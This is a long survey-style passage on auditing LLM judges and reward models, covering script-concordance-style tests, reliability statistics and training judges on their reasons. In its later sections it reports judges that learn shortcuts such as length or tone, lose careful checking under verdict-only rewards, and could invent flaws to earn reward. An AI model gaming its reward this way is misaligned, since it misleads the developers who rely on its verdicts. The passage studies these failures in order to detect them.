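Scores for newer models are scarce. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists SCT-Bench among the benchmarks where a model that has mastered multiple-choice exams may still do poorly, but gives no new results for it. In May 2026, ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* still marked its script concordance test as "Coming soon". GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so these scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

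### A question for an AI judge

All of these studies tested models as clinicians. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* gave language models a role closer to judging, with six of them replacing the expert panel and producing the scoring key for a test that 25 medical students took. Nobody seems to have published a script concordance test of reward models or LLM judges, so the design below is a proposal.

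Suppose a user asks how late in the day they can drink coffee without losing sleep. Answer A recommends stopping six hours before bed and cites a journal article. Answer B recommends stopping after lunch and cites nothing. The question for the judge has the usual three parts:

- If you were inclined to prefer: answer A
- And then you learn: the article cited in A does not exist
- Your preference for A becomes: a number from −2 (much weaker) through 0 (unchanged) to +2 (much stronger)

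A panel of 15 people who know the subject answers first. Their answers might produce this key:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose it | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A judge that answers −1 scores 5/8, or 0.63. One that ignores the invented article and answers 0 still scores 0.25, because two experts also answered 0. Those experts may have had a good reason, perhaps that the advice in A is correct whatever it cites, or they may have overlooked the invented article. The panel should write down its reasons, and the examiner should remove answers that rest on a mistake. This partly answers Custers' objection that experts never have to defend the key.

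The people who write the questions shouldn't also set the scoring key, because they know what each new fact is meant to do. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes a clinical test whose key came from a panel of 13 geriatricians who had no part in writing, reviewing or selecting the cases. A panel of language models would be cheaper, but risky here. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the best AI judges agreed more with one another than with human annotators, so a panel of models could reward a mistake they all share.

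A benchmark described by Epoch AI may already provide some suitable material. Experts rated arguments by hand for qualities such as strength and correctness, and the benchmark measures how closely models' ratings match theirs. To adapt it, the experts could rate the same arguments again after learning a new fact. But only about 50 of the arguments have independent ratings from four to six people, which is enough raters to estimate how much experts agree but too few for a stable scoring key.

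### Asking about a change or measuring it

An auditor can ask a judge how much a new fact would change its preference, as in the question above. The auditor can also measure the change by running the judge twice, once without the fact and once with it. The auditor should repeat both runs and swap the order of the answers, since some judges change their verdicts even when nothing in the case has changed.

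The two methods could give different results. A judge might answer −2 when asked about an invented source but still choose A when giving a verdict. Similarly, the general practitioners in Plymouth claimed to use cues that hardly affected their prescriptions. The measured change in verdicts matters more to a developer, because training and benchmarks use the verdicts.

Results from another kind of test suggest that this difference could be large. Belief-R, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, measures whether models revise a conclusion when new information undermines it and keep it otherwise. *ArgGYM* (2026) reports that one language model revised its conclusion in only 2.4 per cent of the cases that called for it, and in 1.6 per cent after training on logical arguments. The clinical models had the opposite problem, since they reacted to findings that should have changed nothing. This may be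 because Belief-R requires a model to give up a conclusion, while a script concordance test requires only a number, but the models and subjects also differ.

The size of a change also depends on how the auditor expresses it. Suppose a new fact lowers a judge's margin in favour of A by 1.5. If the judge was undecided, the probability that it prefers A falls from 0.50 to 0.18. If it strongly preferred A, with a margin of 3, the probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.82. The fact carried the same weight both times, but the second change looks less than half as large. It is better to compare margins, or to convert an LLM judge's probabilities into log-odds, which are on the same scale:

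margin = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Lineberry and colleagues found that the medical tests hid differences between experts, who gave the same rating to a finding although they had started from different opinions. Recording both the starting opinion and the final one also lets an auditor see such differences.

### Adding a real flaw for a reward model

A scalar reward model is harder to test with a separate new fact because its training data consists of prompts and responses. A note about an invented source would be an unusual input, and the model might respond to its strangeness. The auditor can put the flaw in the response instead. The change in the margin is then

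[r(x, A′) − r(x, B)] − [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] = r(x, A′) − r(x, A)

where A′ is the edited version of A. The score of B cancels out, so the auditor needs only the two versions of A.

The flaw must be one that the model could detect. A reward model can't search a library, so it may be unable to detect that an article is invented. If its score doesn't change, the model may lack the knowledge to spot the flaw, or its score may not depend on whether sources are accurate. An arithmetic error is a better choice. If a user asks how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8, the auditor can change "96" to "86" without altering the length or tone. Any later step that uses the number must change as well, or the score may change because of the contradiction instead of the wrong answer.

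The auditor should also repair flaws, because an edit can lower a score simply by making the text less natural. Suppose that adding an error to a correct answer lowers its score by 0.9, while correcting a similar error in another answer raises its score by only 0.5. If correctness is worth c in both cases and the act of editing costs e, then

−c − e = −0.9 and c − e = 0.5

which gives c = 0.7 and e = 0.2. An auditor who had only added errors would have overestimated the effect of correctness by 0.2.

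A change of −0.7 is much harder to convert into a number from −2 to +2. Rewards have no natural unit, so 0.7 may be large for one model and small for another. Irrelevant edits can help set the range that counts as 0. If edits such as replacing "pencils" with "crayons" move the score by up to 0.2 in either direction, a change of −0.7 is clearly more than noise. But the auditor still has to decide where −1 ends and −2 begins. Against a panel divided like the one in the coffee example, the change counts as −1 and earns 0.63 if the boundary is at −1.0, but counts as −2 and earns 1 if the boundary is at −0.5.

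One solution is to place the boundaries so that the reward model uses each number as often as the panel does. This adjustment makes different models comparable, but it also hides any general tendency to overreact or underreact.

It may be better to ask the experts for probabilities instead of ratings on the five-point scale. Before and after seeing the flaw, each expert estimates how many of 100 informed users would prefer A. If the typical estimate falls from 70 to 20, the log-odds change by −2.2. A reward model whose margin changes by −0.7 has moved in the right direction, but less than a third as far as the experts expect. The two changes are comparable because a reward model's margin is meant to predict the log-odds that people prefer A. The comparison still requires that the model's margins are accurate in general, which the auditor would have to check on ordinary pairs, and that the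 experts are good at estimating such numbers.

### Facts that should change nothing

The test also needs control questions, in which the new fact is irrelevant. In the coffee example, the new fact might be that the lead author of the cited article has moved to another university. Irrelevant facts should resemble the relevant ones in length and subject, so that a judge can't recognise a control question by its form. A judge may treat every new fact as relevant, which could also explain some of the clinical models' mistakes. Instructions that mention that some facts are irrelevant can reduce this problem.

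These controls resemble the label swaps and irrelevant edits in earlier sections, but here they serve as a baseline for the relevant facts. An auditor should report the two kinds of question separately. A model that never changed its mind would score 0 on Belief-R's revision cases and 100 on the others, and the benchmark's headline score is the average, 50. Three invented judges show what the separate results can reveal:

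| Judge | Relevant facts: moved with the panel | Relevant facts: moved against it | Irrelevant facts: moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 per cent | 2 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Q | 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 85 per cent |
| R | 40 per cent | 50 per cent | 5 per cent |

Judge P ignores evidence. Judge Q reacts to almost everything, so its 90 per cent on relevant facts is weak evidence that it can distinguish them from irrelevant ones. Judge R can distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones but often misreads what the relevant ones imply. Some judges will also move in the right direction but too far. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the size of the change with the panel's.

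### Right changes for wrong reasons

A judge can still make the right change for a wrong reason. When told that the article cited in A does not exist, it may shift away from A only because the sentence sounds negative, and its answer would still earn full credit. Wan and colleagues found that students' credited answers seldom rested on faulty reasoning, but their students knew some medicine and had to explain their reasoning before choosing a number. The result may not hold for a judge that has learned to respond to tone.

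Auditors can write questions in which the new fact's tone conflicts with its content. Suppose the judge learns that the article cited in A is real, has won several prizes, and found the opposite of what A claims. A judge that responds to tone will favour A more, while one that understands the fact will favour it less. Such questions detect only the wrong reasons that the auditor has thought of. A judge could also have learned that an answer is worse when its source contradicts it, but be unable to tell when a source does so unless it is told.

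The larger limitation is that the auditor tells the judge about the flaw. In Wang and colleagues' advertisement case, o3-mini never checked in its rationale whether the ads met the 100-character limit. If an auditor had told it that one set of ads was too long, it would probably have marked them down. It could therefore do well on a script concordance test and still overlook the same flaw in ordinary use, when nobody points it out. The medical test has the same limitation, since it supplies the diagnosis. The version for reward models is better because the flaw is in the response and the model has to find it. An auditor can also test LLM judges this way and compare the results with those from the test that mentions the flaw. A judge that responds to a flaw only after somebody mentions it needs to get better at checking for it, whereas one that doesn't respond even then gives the flaw too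 little weight.

### Whether judges respond to real flaws

Some indirect evidence suggests that judges respond to correctness. Sun and colleagues' reward models usually chose the correct answer when formatting favoured neither, although the old model that Fein and colleagues tested could not do so when the answers were similar in length. Both results come from comparing whole answers, which can differ in clarity or style as well as correctness. They don't show how much a score would change if someone replaced one correct number with a wrong one.

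Lukassen and colleagues' test of invented citations is closer to the coffee example. The judges may have preferred answers without a citation because they recognised the citations as false, or because they disliked citations of any kind. The researchers did not tell the judges that the sources were invented, so we can't tell from the verdicts which explanation is right. An auditor could find out by giving a judge the same answer twice, stating once that the cited article exists and supports the claim, and once that it does not exist. A judge that marks the answer down equally both times is reacting to the presence of a citation, not to whether it is real.

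## Case specificity and how many cases a check needs

An AI judge that detects a wrong sum in one answer may miss a false date in the next, so an auditor has to decide how many cases to test before drawing conclusions about the judge. Medical examiners have faced the same decision since the 1970s, when researchers found that a doctor's success with one patient hardly predicts success with another, which is known as case specificity.

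### Looking for a general skill

*Clinical competence* (2007) recounts that before then, researchers had mainly studied general problem-solving ability. If such an ability decided who diagnosed well, a handful of cases would be enough to find the best doctors. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka's studies of doctors at work undermined this idea. Experts and novices used much the same strategy, forming a few hypotheses early and then gathering evidence to test them. The experts differed in thinking of better hypotheses sooner, and performance depended heavily on the case. Scores on different cases typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, performance on one case accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in performance on another.

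Differences in knowledge, such as knowing a lot about hearts and little about kidneys, don't fully explain why a doctor does well on one case and badly on another. Norman, Tugwell and colleagues (1985), in *Knowledge and clinical problem‐solving*, tested this with simulated patients. When two different actors played the same case, the residents' success with one hardly predicted their success with the other (a kappa of only 0.12). Their knowledge of the disease can't have differed much between the two, so something else must have affected the result. Gruppen likewise notes that doctors are inconsistent even across problems with the same diagnosis. Later analyses of medical exams suggest that some general ability carries over from case to case, but it is too small a part of performance for a short test to measure.

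### Dividing up the variation

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for working out where differences in scores come from. Suppose every candidate in an exam answers the same questions about the same cases. Some candidates are better overall, which is what the examiner wants to measure. Some cases are harder, but that affects everyone equally and doesn't change the ranking. The ranking is distorted when a candidate does unusually well or badly on a particular case, or on a particular question within it. With n cases and k questions on each,

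reliability = V(person) ÷ [V(person) + V(person × case)/n + V(person × question)/(n × k)]

Each V is a variance estimated from the scores. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and examiners often aim for 0.8. Adding cases shrinks both error terms, while adding questions to the same cases shrinks only the last one.

In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) applied the method to three Canadian exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each exam had about 35 written cases, each followed by questions on key decisions. The variance between people was the smallest component. The person × question variance averaged 0.1106 and the person × case variance 0.0195, less than a fifth as much. Most of the inconsistency therefore arose within cases. For example, a student might order the right test for a patient but then choose the wrong treatment.

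Under the formula, a fixed number of questions always gives the highest reliability when each question is about a different case. But candidates need time to read each new case. For a fixed exam time, Norman and colleagues found that reliability was lowest with one question per case (0.541) and highest with two or three (0.579).

A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose a candidate has an hour, and needs one minute to read a case and one minute to answer each question:

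| Questions per case | Cases | Total questions | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.0043 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 0.0038 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.0042 |

In general, the best number of questions per case is

k = √[(reading time ÷ answering time) × (V(person × question) ÷ V(person × case))]

which here is √5.7, or about 2.4. For AI judges, the expensive step is having experts prepare a case and its reference reasons. If that takes 20 minutes and each further test of the same case (such as a label swap or an added error) takes 5, the best number is about five, provided that the variances are in the same proportion as in the Canadian exams. Nobody knows whether they are.

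### Is case specificity just noise?

Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, ask whether the phenomenon is partly an artefact of measurement. Several people measuring a thumb with a ruler will get nearly the same result, but measurements of a student's clinical skill vary a lot across stations with different actors, checklists and raters. Psychologists have built theories about how doctors reason on this variation, although it may only reflect poor measurement.

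The Canadian data can't show how much of the person × question variance comes from real gaps in knowledge and how much from lapses that would disappear on another day, because each student answered each question only once. To separate the two, an examiner would have to give the same person the same question again, and the person would remember it.

With an AI judge, an auditor can repeat each case several times. If the judge fails a case on every run, the weakness is specific to that case, but if it fails on only half of them, much of the apparent specificity is noise. Each repeat must be a new judgement, because stored answers make a judge look more consistent than it is. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8 per cent of the repeated judgements in one data collection were identical copies because the service was returning stored answers.

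### Sample sizes

If any two cases correlate at r on average, the reliability of a test with n cases is

R = nr ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Solving for n gives

n = R(1 − r) ÷ [r(1 − R)]

For a reliability of 0.8, this means:

| Correlation between cases | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 10 |

Even 36 cases may be too few. The Canadian exams had about that many, and their reliability was below 0.6, which implies a correlation between cases of only about 0.04. The students were all about to graduate, so they probably differed less in ability than the doctors and trainees in other studies. An exam of this kind would have to be about three times as long to reach a reliability of 0.8.

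These figures are for ranking people and don't show how precisely a test measures any one of them. If a single AI judge gets 80 per cent of 36 cases right, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 points either way. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 680 cases.

Finding bad reasoning behind correct verdicts requires a different calculation. Suppose that 7 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts rest on bad reasons, the rate that Braun and colleagues found among medical students. The chance of seeing at least one in a sample of n correct verdicts is

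1 − 0.93ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one example first exceeds 95 per cent at 42 correct verdicts. A judge with 80 per cent accuracy would need about 53 cases to produce that many. Estimating the rate to within 2 percentage points would take about 625 correct verdicts.

The calculation assumes that bad reasons are scattered at random across cases, but in Munich one heart failure case produced far more bad explanations than any other. Suppose an auditor's cases come in ten equally common types, and a judge reasons badly in only one of them, where the problem affects 70 per cent of correct verdicts. The overall rate is still 7 per cent. If the auditor picks three types at random and examines 14 correct verdicts from each, the chance of finding the problem is only about 30 per cent. Examining more verdicts of the same three types would not help. The 42 verdicts should therefore come from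 as many different types of case as possible.

### Measuring the judge instead of the responses

Generalizability theory requires a researcher to choose an object of measurement, the thing whose differences count as signal. In a medical exam it is the candidate. The natural equivalent in an audit is the AI judge, but most recent studies that apply exam statistics to AI judges measure what the judge is scoring:

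| Object of measurement | Signal | What a judge's peculiarities count as |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Some responses are better | Error, or a hidden part of the signal |
| Systems that wrote them | Some systems are better | Error, if judges disagree |
| Judges | Some judges are better | The thing being measured |

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) examines the scores that people and language models gave to students' writing in a Chinese exam, which are the right thing to study if the goal is dependable marks for the students. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates that differences between judges account for 18 to 29 per cent of the variation in individual scores when judges score five models on the benchmark MT-Bench. This shows that some judges are stricter than others, but not which of them are right.

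If the judge is the object, each verdict or rationale must first be marked right or wrong against a reference. The formula then becomes

reliability = V(judge) ÷ [V(judge) + V(judge × case)/n]

and the number of cases depends on how much the judges differ. Suppose that the judge × case variance is 0.12, a plausible figure when judges are right about 80 per cent of the time. If the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, 48 cases give a reliability of 0.8. If it is only 2 points, the test needs 1,200. The 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested ranged from about 0.76 to 0.82 in accuracy, so the second figure is probably closer for anyone choosing between leading models. Their benchmark had 1,000 cases.

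### Statistics that describe the test

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows what can go wrong when researchers draw conclusions about a judge from measurements of responses. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain. Because Zhu built the answers, the correct verdict on every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims each answer contained, and 180 of its replies were usable.

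Zhu calculated KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items. It was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same as Haiku, so the middling value is not evidence of a mediocre judge. The coefficient mostly reflected how the answers had been put together. In simulations where the judge always made errors at Haiku's rate of 4.72 per cent, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

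The two values matched closely partly by luck. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered within certain answers and questions, which raised it again. A judge that repeats its mistakes can therefore look more reliable than one that makes the same number of mistakes at random.

Zhu's other two statistics concern pass marks. Both are reasonable measures for a test, but neither measures how often the judge's decisions are right. With a pass mark of between four and seven claims, Haiku's pass-or-fail decisions were right 90 to 96 per cent of the time. The dependability index Φ(λ) was only 0.52 to 0.74 for Haiku, and 0.54 to 0.68 for a perfect judge, because it measures how far scores lie from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85 for a perfect judge, because it treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set and so counts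 the choice of claims as a source of error.

Comparing Haiku's verdicts directly with the correct ones was much more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4 per cent of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Zhu tested one judge on artificial answers, so these rates may not apply elsewhere, but the argument about the statistics doesn't depend on them.

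### An item response study

Item response theory models each answer on a test as the result of a person's ability and the properties of the question. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, adapted it to seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They put the response being judged in the place of the person, and four versions of the judge's prompt in the place of the questions. One was the original, and the others had typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The probability that the judge gives a response a score of at least k is

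P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the quality of the response as the judge perceives it, b is the quality above which a score of k or more is more likely than not, and a is how sharply the judge separates responses above and below b. Each version of the prompt has its own a and its own b for each score, but a response's θ is the same for all four versions.

The researchers used this model to calculate how much a judge's scoring varied between prompts. They also calculated a "marginal reliability", the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error. No judge met their thresholds for both measures on every criterion. Larger judge models generally did better on text but not on images.

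Choi and colleagues interpret a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unfit to judge. Zhu objects that the figure also depends on how much the responses differ, and Choi and colleagues' own results support this objection. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 for whether dialogue responses were understandable, though at least some of them can probably judge this. The scale had only two points, and few of the responses may have been incomprehensible. On naturalness, GPT-4o scored 0.57 with a three-point scale and 0.95 with a five-point one, so it is hard to conclude from the first figure that the model can't judge naturalness.

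### When more questions don't help

Anand measured systems instead of individual responses, using about 350,000 scores. Nine judges rated 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a new set, whose questions were chosen because systems answered them differently.

Suppose one judge likes wordy answers and one system writes them. The judge will overrate that system on every question, so asking more questions won't average the error away. With a single judge, reliability therefore can't rise above

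V(system) ÷ [V(system) + V(system × judge)]

however many questions there are. Anand estimated this ceiling for the full panel and for its six current models, leaving out an old judge, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate:

| Questions from | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| New set | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |

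On the MT-Bench questions, differences between systems accounted for only 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores. Anand also collected 17 MT-Bench improvements reported in published papers, and all were smaller than the smallest difference that a single judge could reliably detect.

How the judge was asked mattered more than the number of questions. Replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. Having judges choose between two answers instead of scoring each one raised the ceiling to 0.986, though this estimate is based on only 11 systems. It also introduced a bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

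Anand's warning about adding questions applies differently when the AI judge is being measured. Adding cases then helps, because the judge's good and bad luck on particular cases averages out. But the experts who supply the reference verdicts are now in the position of Anand's single judge. Any bias they share affects every case, so adding cases can't remove it.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how much the choice of human raters can matter. Two groups had rated the same 1,600 summaries. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so either group would have passed a check for noise and been accepted as a reference. Anand, using the same collection of summaries, found that the crowdworkers hardly distinguished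 between the systems. The two findings are compatible if the crowdworkers agreed about individual summaries but gave the systems similar ratings on average.

### From one subject to another

Language models as test takers seem less case-specific than doctors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two studies in which models' scores on different benchmarks correlated at 0.56 and 0.73 on average. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.1 to 0.3 for doctors, because a benchmark score averages many questions rather than coming from a single case. The models also range from weak to very strong, which raises the correlations between their scores.

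Being good at a subject seems to help a model judge work in that subject. Across eight open models, *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between how well a model solved mathematics problems and how well it judged solutions to them. It is less clear whether good judgement in one subject predicts good judgement in another.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) offers some evidence. For most of its subjects, a judge must pick the one correct response out of four. It lists the scores of 21 leading reward models and LLM judges, four of which show how uneven they can be:

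| Judge | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 91.8 | 97.6 |

Of the 21 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in mathematics and lowest in recognising answers that stayed on topic. The ten correlations between pairs of these subjects average about 0.08. They range from 0.74 (mathematics and precise instructions) to −0.51 (mathematics and staying on topic), although the negative one comes almost entirely from two Gemini models. The average across judges in general is probably higher, because the list includes only judges with high overall scores, and a judge that is weak in one subject must be strong in another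 to appear on it. But developers usually choose among leading judges, and within that group a good score in one subject does little to predict scores in the others.

Safety judges show a similar pattern. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on three sets of requests and responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The judges' scores on one set did not correlate significantly with their scores on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst on requests in four languages but the best on English requests that used recent slang or referred to recent events. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. With 13 judges, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so the study may have missed a moderate one.

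Agreement with experts also varies between tasks within medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found correlations between judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94. The studies also used different judges, so differences between tasks explain only part of this range.

There is much less evidence about rationales. Wang and colleagues' two rankings of judges by rationale consistency agreed mainly on the weaker judges, and the judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study acknowledged labels less often for stories than for explanations. Until someone measures how sound the same judges' reasons are across several subjects, auditors should test a judge in each subject where they plan to use it.

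### Repeatable but unsound

A judge that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict every time it sees a given pair, even though its reasoning is bad. Averaging over more runs, prompts or judges doesn't correct a shortcut they all share, and can make the result look more trustworthy.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show that the usual checks can miss a bias. Three imaginary language models score 120 requests written by learners of English, using four prompts and five runs each. Kishore programmed the models to give extra credit for length. Repeated runs of a single model and prompt still agreed closely, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94. Averaging over all the prompts and models gave a reliability of 0.93, and the averages correlated at 0.88 with simulated human scores. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between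 model and human scores with the length of each response. The gap grew by 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for every standard deviation of length.

The bias also raised the reliability figure. Every model favoured long responses, so length added to the consistent differences between responses, which the formula counts as signal. Anand found signs of the same effect in real data, where length explained 13 to 17 per cent of the differences between systems on the public benchmarks. Some of that may reflect quality, since longer answers can be better. On the new set of questions, which specified format and length, scores no longer correlated with length.

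Real judges can also be reliable without agreeing with people. On image tasks, Choi and colleagues' judges had marginal reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, higher than on most of the text tasks, but their scores hardly correlated with human ratings. In Anand's analysis of the summaries, expanding the test from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking of the 16 systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 on Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement. At every test size, the judges identified only 23 to 32 per cent of the experts' top three systems, compared with 19 per cent expected by chance.

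Measuring the judge itself doesn't solve this problem if the auditor scores only its verdicts. If the longer answer is better in 70 per cent of pairs, a judge that picks the answer with more words will score about 70 per cent. Testing it on a thousand more pairs of the same kind would confirm that accuracy without revealing that the judge only counts words.

An auditor could instead have experts mark each rationale as sound or unsound and apply the same formulas to those marks. The experts would add another source of error, as the physicians who graded GPT-4V's explanations did, so at least two should mark each rationale. If a judge gives no reasons, the auditor could score its responses to controlled edits.

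## What happens when judges are trained on their reasons

If a judge gives bad reasons, developers can try to train it to give better ones. But most developers reward a generative reward model only for its verdicts, which can make its reasons worse.

### Training on verdicts alone

Wang and colleagues trained language models as judges on HelpSteer3's preference data in two ways. In one run, the judge earned a reward of 1 when its choice matched the human label and 0 otherwise. In the other, the reward also depended on its reasons. The judges earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts in both runs. But in the verdict-only run, rationale consistency (the share of the experts' reasons that the judge recovered) fell from 0.25 before training to 0.21 afterwards. On the separate creative-writing cases, it fell from 0.24 to 0.17.

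The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1 check each stated reason for seven flaws. The examples below are invented and use the leap-year question.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Style only | "B sets out its steps in a list." |
| Generic correctness | "A is more accurate." |
| Generic relevance | "A answers the question better." |
| One-sided praise | "A is clear and direct," with no mention of B |
| Unfalsifiable claim | "A shows a deeper understanding." |
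| Non sequitur | "A is short, so it must be right." |
| Contradiction | "Both totals are right," followed by "B's total is wrong." |

One-sided praise rose from 18 to 62 per cent of reasons in the verdict-only run. Unfalsifiable claims and reasons about style also became more common. Some one-sided praise is true and relevant ("A counts 29 February"), so not all of that 62 per cent are bad reasons. But a judge that only praises the winner does not show that it compared the two responses.

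This can happen because of how the judge is trained. It attempts each case several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. In the advertisement case, the judge might count the characters in every ad in one attempt and praise the emoji in another. If both attempts choose the right set of ads, both score 1, so training doesn't favour the counting. Wang and colleagues infer that the judge replaces laborious checks with simple cues that earn the same reward. Their reward doesn't penalise effort, however, so the risk of error may matter more than the effort itself. The judge has more chances to make a mistake in a long check, and it receives no reward if a mistake leads to the wrong choice.

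Having only two possible verdicts makes the problem worse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model seldom reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid steps, whereas a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. In the paper's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, 26 per cent of the model's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique.

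Lai and colleagues saw a similar decline in sound reasoning. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, that share changed by no more than about 2 points on any of three benchmarks.

### Rewarding verdicts and reasons together

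In the other run, Wang and colleagues multiplied two scores:

reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score, which is 1 or 0, is multiplied by the score for reasons, so a judge earns nothing if it chooses the right response for useless reasons, or if it finds all the experts' reasons and then chooses the wrong response. Adding the scores would have given either judge half the maximum.

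The rationale score is average precision, a measure from research on search engines. Each time a reason on the judge's list matches one of the experts' reasons, the judge earns the share of its list up to that point that matches. The total is then divided by the number of expert reasons. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge found two of them. If these come first and second on its list, the score is

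(1/1 + 2/2) ÷ 4 = 0.50

If they come fourth and fifth, it is

(1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.16

The judge therefore gets a higher reward for putting the experts' reasons first. But a false or irrelevant reason at the end of the list doesn't lower the reward, and a lucky guess there raises it slightly. The researchers fix the length of the list when they test a judge but not when they train it, so the judge can pad its list during training.

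The combined reward raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 cases to 0.37. It also improved the judges' accuracy on two outside benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small differences in content when the style varies, and JudgeBench consists of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Judge and benchmark | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
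|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The most striking gain was on JudgeBench's code questions, where the larger judge's score rose from 76.2 to 95.2 per cent. The published percentages imply only 42 such questions, so the judge got eight more right.

Wang and colleagues also used the larger judges to train another language model, which they tested on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of demanding user requests. The model scored 69.1 on creative writing when trained with the judge that had learned from reasons, and 62.0 when trained with the verdict-only judge. On the benchmark's other hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, but the confidence intervals overlap.

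One variant, which rewarded only the reasons, failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. It had learned to write reasons that matched the experts' without using them to decide. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the verdict score discourages such contradictions, but a judge could still pick the winner by a shortcut and then write reasons that match the experts'.

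### Checking whether reported flaws are real

MetaJudge needs a list of human reasons for every training case. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. The grader describes any flaws it finds and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on how close this score was to a mathematician's. A grader could therefore earn full reward on a proof that deserved 0 by giving it 0 and describing an error that wasn't there.

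The researchers' remedy, meta-verification, uses a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws the grader reports exist and justify its score. To train it, they had mathematicians rate the quality of the grader's analyses. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a correct score supported by an invented flaw could receive no reward.

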